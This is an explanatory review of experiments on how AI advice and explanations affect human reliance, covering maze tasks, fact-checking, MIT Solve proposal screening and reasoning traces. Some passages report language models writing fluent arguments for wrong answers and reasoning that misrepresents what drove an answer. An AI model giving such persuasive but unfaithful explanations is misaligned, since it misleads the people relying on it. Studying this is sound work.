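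Half of the participants saw only the model's overall verdict. The other half saw decomposed advice, which added one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on written details such as mileage and age. Half of each group also saw a short explanation with every verdict. The table gives the results for the four groups of 60, with the first two columns rounded to whole percentages.

| Advice shown | Accepted right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
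|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rises down the table, but every group scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all of the advice. Across both kinds of advice, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%, *p* = 0.515).

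Because three quarters of the advice was right, a general increase in agreement would raise accuracy, so the paper does not treat the gain as a sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. That would require explanations to raise acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance rose by 4.7 points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice, but a test of whether the effect of explanations depended on the advice being right gave a p-value of about 0.4. A general increase in agreement would fit these results just as well. However, each participant saw only four listings with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

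The combined effect of explanations and separate verdicts looks even more like a general increase in agreement. Between the first row of the table and the last, people accepted right advice 9.6 points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often. If they had agreed more often regardless of whether the advice was right, the two changes would have been equal.

One possible reason is that the explanations described how the model reached its verdict but added no new evidence about the car. A buyer who reads that the mileage justifies the price has already seen the mileage in the listing. The experimenters also instructed the model not to mention conflicts between the photographs and written details when it explained its overall verdict, so this explanation could not warn people that the evidence was mixed.

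The separate verdicts could reveal such a conflict, but showing them did not affect decisions when they disagreed. When they agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and reduced overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the experimenters had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. The same model produced both verdicts and could make the same mistake in each. Participants never learned the correct answers, so they could not discover that the advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

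## When checking an explanation is easier than solving the task

A person has to read a beer review to check the words highlighted in it, and by then they have their own opinion. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations did so little in earlier experiments because checking them took this kind of effort, and that an explanation should reduce overreliance when checking it is much easier than doing the task. They tested this in five experiments in which a total of 731 people worked on mazes.

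### Effort and reward as utilities

Someone who gets advice with an explanation can accept the advice, check it using the explanation, or do the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the choice in words and group checking and working alone together as "engaging with the task". A simple version in symbols keeps all three apart. Let *b* be the value of a right answer, *p* the chance that the AI is right, *s* the effort of solving the task and *c* the effort of checking the explanation, all in the same units. Suppose that solving always gives the right answer, that checking always reveals whether the advice is right, and that people who find it wrong go on to solve the task. Then the three options are worth

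*accept: p·b*

*check: b − c − (1 − p)·s*

*solve: b − s*

Checking beats accepting when *c* is less than *(1 − p)(b − s)*, and it beats solving when *c* is less than *p·s*.

In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 100 units, except in the last row, where it is worth 300.

| Situation | Effort to solve | Effort to check | Accept | Check | Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
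| Easy maze, highlighted path | 5 | 4 | 80 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard maze, highlighted path | 40 | 8 | 80 | 84 | 60 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 | 30 | 80 | 62 | 60 |
| Hard maze, written directions, higher reward | 40 | 30 | 240 | 262 | 260 |

On the easy maze, people would solve the maze themselves with or without an explanation. On the hard maze, they would accept the advice if they had no explanation or only written directions, but a highlighted path would make checking the advice the best option. A higher reward would make even the written directions worth checking.

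The formula also implies that people should check less as the AI improves. If the AI in the second row were right 95% of the time, accepting its answers would be worth 95 and checking them 90. People would accept all the AI's remaining mistakes, even though checking would take little effort and catch every one.

### The maze experiments

Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. Someone guessing at random would pick the AI's wrong exit 25% of the time. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

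Vasconcelos and colleagues used easy (10 × 10 grid), medium (25 × 25) and hard (50 × 50) mazes. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, some also saw the path highlighted on the maze, and others got the path as written directions (such as "left, up, right"). One experiment also paid participants a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The table shows how each change affected overreliance. The estimates are on the statistical model's scale, where zero means no change, and are not percentage points.

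| Change | Mazes | Estimated effect on overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, no explanation | – | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Adding a highlighted path, with bonuses | Hard | −2.47 | −3.36 to −1.72 |
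| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | Medium | +1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | Hard | +1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |

These results mostly match the predictions. The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes, where it also made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium mazes too. Written directions did no better than no explanation at any difficulty. Raising the bonus fiftyfold reduced overreliance less than half as much as the highlighted path did in the same experiment.

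Another 31 people did hard mazes with explanations that made mistakes easier to see. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped when it hit a wall. For the other 15, it turned blue after the wall. None of those 15 accepted a wrong answer, but each saw only three, so the 0% overreliance rate is based on 45 decisions. The blue line also appeared only when the AI was wrong, which made it as much a warning as an explanation. A system that can tell when its path crosses a wall could look for another path before answering.

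The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for a maze with the suggestion plus an explanation. The lower offer changed until the two options seemed about equally good to them. People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This fits the idea that people value explanations that save effort. But they may not have used the explanations to check the AI, since the first experiment found no clear reduction in overreliance on medium mazes.

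### Applying the account to earlier experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed on the review tasks because judging a review is already easy, and on the LSAT because the arguments were too complicated. In the plate experiment, adding up a list of ingredients took about as much effort as judging the plate. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also says that explanations failed on a reading comprehension exercise because checking them was as hard as doing the exercise.

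This is plausible, but nobody had measured the effort of checking in those experiments. Without that measurement, it is easy to blame any failure on the explanation being too hard to check. Before the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried a more realistic task in two pre-registered experiments. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The researchers stopped early because there seemed to be no large effect. They think five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants did describe skimming or searching the text. Still, the main evidence for their account comes from a task they adopted after this one had failed.

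The account also does not easily explain experiments in which explanations increased overreliance. If checking takes as much effort as solving, an explanation should make no difference. To increase overreliance, it must change something else, such as how accurate people think the AI is. In the hard maze above, checking is worth up to 12 units of effort to someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time. If the explanation persuades them that the AI is right 90% of the time, checking is worth only up to 6 units.

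*Beyond the Black Box* includes this belief in a mathematical model of a person with limited attention. In the model, a little explanation saves effort without changing decisions, while more explanation reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. More explanation can also increase mental effort when the person is short of time, faces a complex task and doubts the AI, which is when they most need help.

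### Whether the explanation lets people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. A person can quickly trace a path that an AI proposes through a large maze, even though finding one would be slow. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm, a sentence from a trusted source saying so is enough to verify it. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

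Small changes to a task can make an explanation useless for checking. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to pick the closest one. A path to the AI's chosen exit shows only that the exit can be reached. To check that it is the closest, people would also need to see the shortest paths to the other two. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer than whether it helps people check that answer. A path that software worked out after the AI had chosen an exit would be just as easy to trace.

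Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they had no explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results.

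Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found what looks like the opposite of the maze result. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights showing which words had counted for and against it. Zhang and colleagues rated a biography as hard if people working without AI disagreed about the answer. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy biographies, but not on hard ones.

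The two experiments make tasks hard in different ways. A large maze takes longer to solve but still has one clear answer. A hard biography fits several professions, though it takes no longer to read. Highlighted words can't show which profession is right, so people need some idea of the answer already. Many decisions people want AI help with, such as reading an ambiguous medical scan, are hard in this second way. The evidence is modest, though. The effect of explanations on agreement with wrong advice varied significantly with difficulty (*p* = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (*p* = 0.118).

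Explanations have also reduced overreliance outside mazes. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested one task with text and one with tables of data. Explanations that showed similar cases reduced overreliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone, while feature-based explanations led people to accept wrong advice. People can compare a new case with a similar one whose outcome is known, though this doesn't verify the answer the way a path through a maze does.

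### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

Fact-checking is a more realistic test of verifiability, because a source can confirm or contradict an AI's verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had 208 people assess eight claims. Each claim came with a language model's verdict and a percentage showing how certain the model was. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw a written explanation of the model's level of certainty. Everyone could click to read the two documents behind the verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

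| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. People who saw prose explanations opened less of the evidence but were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations seem to have saved them some reading without making their decisions better or worse, much like the low levels of explanation in *Beyond the Black Box*.

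Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, but it doesn't show that evidence reduces overreliance, because every group had access to it. Even with the documents one click away, people used 36% of the wrong verdicts overall. The documents did not name their sources, which some participants said made them hard to trust fully.

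The experiment also pushed people towards judging the AI. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true or false. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, which they had little use for when the evidence was enough to answer the question. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit for each claim.

### Higher stakes and "I don't know"

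The cost-benefit account predicts that people will be more careful when mistakes have worse consequences for them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how people respond when they can decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some could get advice from a language model that the researchers had chosen because it almost always got these questions wrong.

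In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
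|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically, with reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice on fewer questions, 4.93 instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the next. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of correct answers rose from 7% without stakes to 14% with them, so people must have rejected more of the wrong advice. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

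In the last experiment, people with AI and money at stake got about 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, losing an average of 6.5 cents a question. People without AI lost less than 1 cent a question, mostly because they declined to answer so many, which cost them nothing.

With these stakes, answering is worthwhile only if people think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people playing for money rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 with AI and 38 without. If people with AI really were that confident, answering was a reasonable choice based on a badly mistaken belief. Incentives can make people weigh their options more carefully, but they don't correct a false belief about how accurate the AI is.

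The film questions also gave people little to check. In the maze experiments, a higher bonus gave people a reason to trace a path that was already on the screen. With the film questions, the AI gave a short answer, and people who doubted it had to remember the film or look elsewhere. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone did either. They point out that nobody has tested whether people would be as reluctant to say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right.

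### Guessing the cost of a check

The cost-benefit account assumes that people have some idea how much effort a check will take before they start. In the maze experiments, participants first solved mazes alone, then practised with the AI, and found out after each maze whether they were right. Vasconcelos and colleagues added this practice because people in pilot studies had behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. So by the time the experimenters measured overreliance, participants knew how long it took to solve a maze or trace a path, and had seen the AI make mistakes.

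People reading an unfamiliar explanation don't have this experience. They have to read at least some of it to find out whether they can check it, and that reading is already part of the effort of checking. They may skip an explanation that would have exposed a mistake in seconds, or work through a long one that can't settle the question. The maze experiments show how people choose once they know how much effort checking takes, but not how well they estimate that effort beforehand.

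People must also guess how accurate the AI is, which participants in the film experiments got badly wrong. Fok and Weld's preferred definition of appropriate reliance has the same problem. They consider it appropriate for people to follow an AI when they can expect it to do better than they would themselves, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. But whether people can expect this depends on the information they have.

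Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to go through feature-based explanations for each patient. They asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence would give them a better idea of how often the tool is right, but it wouldn't help them recognise the patients for whom it is wrong.

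## Written rationales in the screening of innovation proposals

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social enterprises, received more than 2,200 applications for its global challenges in 2024. Its staff read them first and reject about half, so that outside judges spend their time on the better ones. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model's advice could help with this first reading, and whether a written rationale changed how people used the advice.

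Screeners check each proposal against five criteria, and failing any one of them means rejection:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
2. The solution has at least reached the prototype stage.
3. It addresses the challenge question.
4. It is powered by technology.
5. It is good enough that an outside reviewer should take the time to read and score it.

MIT Solve's staff told the researchers that they consider the second, third and fourth criteria objective, and the first and fifth matters of opinion or gut instinct.

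The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4. For each criterion, the model wrote its reasoning, a rationale of around 200 words and a percentage likelihood that the proposal would pass. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals, so the researchers required at least 75% on every criterion for a recommendation to pass, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. They drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a challenge on health equity, and GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of them.

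The 72 experts were 20 MIT Solve staff members and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. The 156 community screeners were 113 business undergraduates and 43 people from a programme for students and recent graduates. Each participant worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, GPT-4's recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendations with the rationales. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, or about 21 for each proposal in each condition.

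### Agreement with GPT-4

The next table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. Any match in the first column is a coincidence, because those screeners never saw the recommendation. The middle two rows follow from Lane and colleagues' published estimates.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
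| Reject on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone had a large effect. Adding a rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion. In those cases, it raised agreement by about 12 percentage points (*p* = 0.006). Judging from the published averages, about 17 of the 48 proposals were in this group, so the rationales changed roughly 4% of all decisions.

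Experts and community screeners responded similarly to advice to reject proposals, so knowing the field did not protect the experts on judgment calls. Experts working with AI agents also have to decide how far to defer on such calls.

This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. A screener who doubts that a product has reached the prototype stage can look for a prototype in the application. But no passage in the application can settle whether the proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so the screener has less evidence to weigh against a well-written case for rejection. Even the objective criteria were not clear-cut, however. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on one of them, 41% of the people working without AI passed it.

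### Changes between versions of the paper

Lane and colleagues have published several accounts of this experiment, and their emphasis has shifted from how AI can make screening stricter to how rationales can weaken human review. In 2024 they led with the findings that people with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal and that the effect on subjective criteria was 12 points. A conference version by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), also called *The Narrative AI Advantage*, stressed the need for "AI interaction expertise", meaning skill at interpreting and questioning AI advice. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for managers, suggested that generative AI could make screening more rigorous because screeners who used it rejected more proposals, but this is true only if the extra rejections were deserved.

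A supplementary analysis in the 2024 paper had already suggested the opposite. According to external judges' ratings, people who saw only the recommendation selected better proposals than either people without AI or people who saw rationales.

In the 2025 version of the paper, retitled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that both groups with AI advice outperformed people without it. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve on the recommendation alone, and the researchers warned that rationales might lead people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

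The newest version is less favourable to rationales. It finds that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales, according to Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone, adds that a panel of four experts set the benchmark. Rationales led people to advance fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that it would have advanced. Agreement with GPT-4 was still about 75% in both groups with AI advice and 54% without it. Neither article gives a figure for the change in accuracy.

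Both articles call the 228 participants experienced evaluators, although half were undergraduates on a business course. Okoone also says people accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time overall, but in the 2024 paper that figure is an average across all three conditions, so it includes people who received no recommendation.

In every version that compares quality, rationales did not improve on the recommendation alone. The versions differ on whether people who read rationales still did better than people without AI. The description of the benchmark also changed, from external judges' ratings to in-depth expert evaluations to a panel of four, so some of the difference may come from using a different benchmark.

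### Productive overrides

Wright reports that, according to the newest version, rationales suppress productive overrides, meaning that people correct less of the AI's wrong advice. Because there are only two possible decisions, people who don't correct wrong advice are following it, so this is the same result as more overreliance.

Whether this lowers accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a rationale raises agreement with GPT-4's subjective rejections by 11.5 points, whether the rejections are right or wrong. Accuracy on these proposals then falls by 4.6 points if the panel agrees with 30% of the rejections, and rises by 4.6 points if it agrees with 70%. Across all 48 proposals, accuracy would fall or rise by about 1.6 points. A fairly small change in the panel's opinions could therefore turn an apparent benefit into an apparent harm, even if the screeners' decisions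 stayed the same.

The total also doesn't show which mistakes people make. If a rationale leads people to reject more proposals, they will accept fewer weak ones but also reject more strong ones. A weak proposal that gets through MIT Solve's first screening takes up some of a reviewer's time, but later judges can still reject it, whereas a strong proposal that fails the first screening gets no second reading.

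### A coherent story as a shortcut

Lane and colleagues propose that screeners use a rationale's coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the recommendation is sound. In their 2025 analysis, they attributed the higher agreement to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across the five criteria. The same model wrote all five rationales, but when they are consistent they can look like five separate reasons to reject a proposal. Participants in the used-car experiment seem to have made a similar mistake when they treated two matching verdicts from one model as confirmation.

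It is sensible to look for coherence in an argument between people, because someone with a bad case will often struggle to make it fit the facts. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) studied how one person can shape another's interpretation of objective information by offering a story that makes sense of it. They found that how well a story fit the facts was a key factor in how persuasive it was.

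A language model may have less trouble matching its rationale to its verdict. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning and rationale before producing the percentage, so the text influenced the verdict and the two were likely to match. Lane and colleagues also note that the same prompt and proposal can produce different evaluations on different runs. A screener who sees one fluent rationale cannot tell whether a second run would have produced an equally fluent one for the opposite verdict.

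The newest version, as Wright quotes it, describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". This could happen simply because reading a rationale takes time. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 200-word rationale takes most of a minute, and people with rationales spent no longer on each proposal than anyone else. Those who read the rationales must have had less time for the proposal, however persuasive the text was. Lost time can't be the full explanation, because it should also have raised agreement with objective rejections, and that agreement didn't rise.

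A group that read equally long but empty rationales would have helped separate these explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included such a control in one of its tests of written explanations, and attributed gains in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. But its judges were language models, so this result is at most a hint about how people behave.

### Mouse clicks and overrides

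If rationales replace checking, people who look more closely at a proposal should be more willing to override the AI. Lane and colleagues logged mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff and used the number of clicks to measure engagement.

How engagement, measured in clicks, related to agreement with GPT-4 depended on the type of advice. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on an objective criterion and gave a rationale, the odds that a person would pass it anyway were 33% higher for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of clicks (about 2.7 times as many clicks). The estimate for people who saw only the recommendation was smaller and not significant. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective criteria, people who clicked more were more likely to agree with the rejection, particularly without a rationale, where the same increase in clicks went with 19% lower odds of passing the proposal.

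The link between engagement and overrides appeared for objective rejections, where rationales had not increased agreement. Lane and colleagues suggest that people who saw an unexplained subjective rejection searched the proposal for what was wrong with it, while a rationale made that search seem unnecessary. This is plausible, but total clicks did not differ significantly between the three conditions (*p* = 0.090), so there is no clear sign that rationales made people look less.

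According to the 2024 abstract, deeper engagement "led to" more overrides. The experiment can't establish causation, because the researchers assigned rationales at random but let people click as much as they liked. Someone who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked around to find support, as Lane and colleagues suggest. A confusing proposal could also cause both more clicking and more disagreement. Clicks are a crude measure of engagement, since a person can read a page carefully without touching the mouse. The analysis also counted all overrides, including those where GPT-4 was right.

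To find out whether closer reading causes productive overrides, researchers would have to assign some people to read more closely and compare their decisions with a benchmark.

### Neutral and persuasive rationales

Another experiment used tasks with known answers and varied how persuasive the rationales were meant to be. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half read short profiles from census data and judged whether each person earned more than a certain amount. The other half used facts such as study time and absences to judge whether secondary-school students had passed a course.

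All participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which was right on roughly 67% to 69% of the student profiles and 72% to 76% of the census profiles. One group on each task saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, all of similar length. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each.

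Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and lower their accuracy, but neither prediction held. The neutral explanations raised reliance most, and were the only ones to raise it significantly over the AI's prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive ones came close. The extremely persuasive ones had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found their exaggerated and manipulative language unconvincing and off-putting.

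An ordinary, neutral paragraph was enough to increase agreement. This matters for the idea of coherence as a shortcut, because it suggests that a rationale does not need forceful language to have this effect. Instructing a model to write plainly therefore cannot be relied on to remove it.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions (*p* = 0.44). In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling the two apart.

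The null result for accuracy doesn't rule out a small effect. With 80 people per version and 20 decisions each, a comparison between two versions is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. If explanations had raised agreement by five points on right and wrong predictions alike, people's accuracy would have risen by only two points with an AI that was right 70% of the time.

Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when the explanations were persuasive (18 and 19 out of 80) than when they saw only the prediction (24) or neutral explanations (25). That difference could easily be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the timer started only once the whole text had appeared.

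Both experiments show that written rationales can increase reliance without making decisions more accurate. Reliance does not always increase, though. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues in which most people found narratives more convincing than standard feature-based explanations and understood the model's reasoning better, but did not agree with its decisions more often.

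### Whether a judgment call can be wrong

A prediction in the student task is wrong if the student's actual result contradicts it. In the newest account of the MIT Solve experiment, a rejection is instead considered wrong if four experts would not have made it, so calling agreement with such a rejection overreliance assumes that the experts were right.

For the fifth criterion, the right answer depends partly on how many proposals MIT Solve has the capacity to review. MIT Solve wanted to pass fewer than half of the proposals, but people without AI passed 68%. In interviews, screeners described giving a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they saw no clear reason to reject it. If reviewers have time for 20 proposals and 30 are worth reading, screeners have to reject ten good ones, and a panel that judges each proposal on its merits will count those ten rejections as mistakes.

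The 75% threshold causes a similar problem. Suppose GPT-4 gives a proposal a 70% chance of meeting the fifth criterion. The screener sees a recommendation to reject it, but with a 65% threshold the proposal would have passed on that criterion. If the panel would have advanced the proposal, the error comes as much from the researchers' choice of threshold as from the model's assessment.

A panel of four can also split evenly, and another four experts might have decided a close case differently. The experts in the experiment were more consistent than the community screeners when they worked without AI, which is some reason to prefer their judgment. But experts can be consistent because they share habits, which would matter most for the unconventional proposals that Lane and colleagues worry about losing. Later success would be a more independent test, but a rejected venture may never get the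 funding it needs to succeed, and Lane and colleagues note that the quality of creative work is often hard to measure even after it is finished.

The 12-point increase in agreement does not depend on the expert benchmark. Lane and colleagues assigned the rationales at random, so the increase shows that the rationales changed people's decisions on similar proposals. Establishing whether those decisions improved does require a benchmark. The conclusion that they did not improve would be stronger if it held for each of the four experts separately, and with the closest cases left out.

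In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve describes an AI screening tool it has since used, which gives each proposal a probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review".

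## Language models that show their reasoning

GPT-4 wrote rationales for MIT Solve because the researchers asked for them, but chatbots now give reasons with almost every answer, whether or not the user wants any. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people prefer longer replies.

Most often, the user sees a short argument alongside the answer. A reasoning trace can be many times longer than the answer and include false starts and second thoughts. DeepSeek makes R1's traces available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

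### Whether the text describes how the model reached its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. An argument for an answer doesn't have to be faithful to be convincing. To prepare their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each.

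A reasoning trace can help a model reach an answer without describing the computation behind it, though it might seem more reliable because it comes before the answer. The model takes in its own earlier text as it writes, so the trace can affect the answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers after traces that meant nothing to a reader, and others that found only a loose link between the correctness of the trace and that of the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that written reasoning can misrepresent the factors that determined the answer. For example, a model might choose option A because A was the answer to every earlier question, but give reasons that concern only the subject of the question.

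A summary of a reasoning trace can lose more of the reasoning. Palod and colleagues had a second model condense R1's traces to under 250 words. On one calculus problem, R1's trace included a proof that a shortcut was valid before using it. The summary gave the shortcut without the proof, so readers could not tell whether R1 had justified it.

People are not good at recognising which explanation is closest to a record of the model's reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of R1's own reasoning traces, but for 83.0% of the arguments that a different model wrote afterwards to defend R1's answers.

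Fok and Weld's argument that faithfulness matters little applies to single decisions. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's next answer, or to find out whether an answer depended on something that should not have affected it.

### Explanations and links to sources

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links separately. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable links, or with both. Each participant saw every version once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and never learned which answers were right. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

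| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

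Explanations raised agreement with Theta by 11.0 points when it was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The second increase alone could be due to chance, since its standard error is about three points. The evidence is clearer that participants could not tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Explanations also made participants less curious to ask a follow-up question. They wanted to ask one about two thirds of the time without explanations or links, compared with 28% of the time with an explanation.

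Links raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Participants opened a link about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but did not open one. Some of this difference may be because people who already doubted the answer were more likely to click. The links in the experiment were also real and relevant, while links in commercial products sometimes aren't.

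Adding an explanation or links made people more confident in their decisions even when Theta was wrong. Confidence rose from 4.92 out of 7 to 5.47 with an explanation and to 5.43 with links. Links helped people find errors, but they also made people more confident in the errors they missed.

Follow-up prompts seem to do little to change people's answers. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then asked them to answer the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain step by step. Participants gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

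### Flaws that readers notice

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident on three questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

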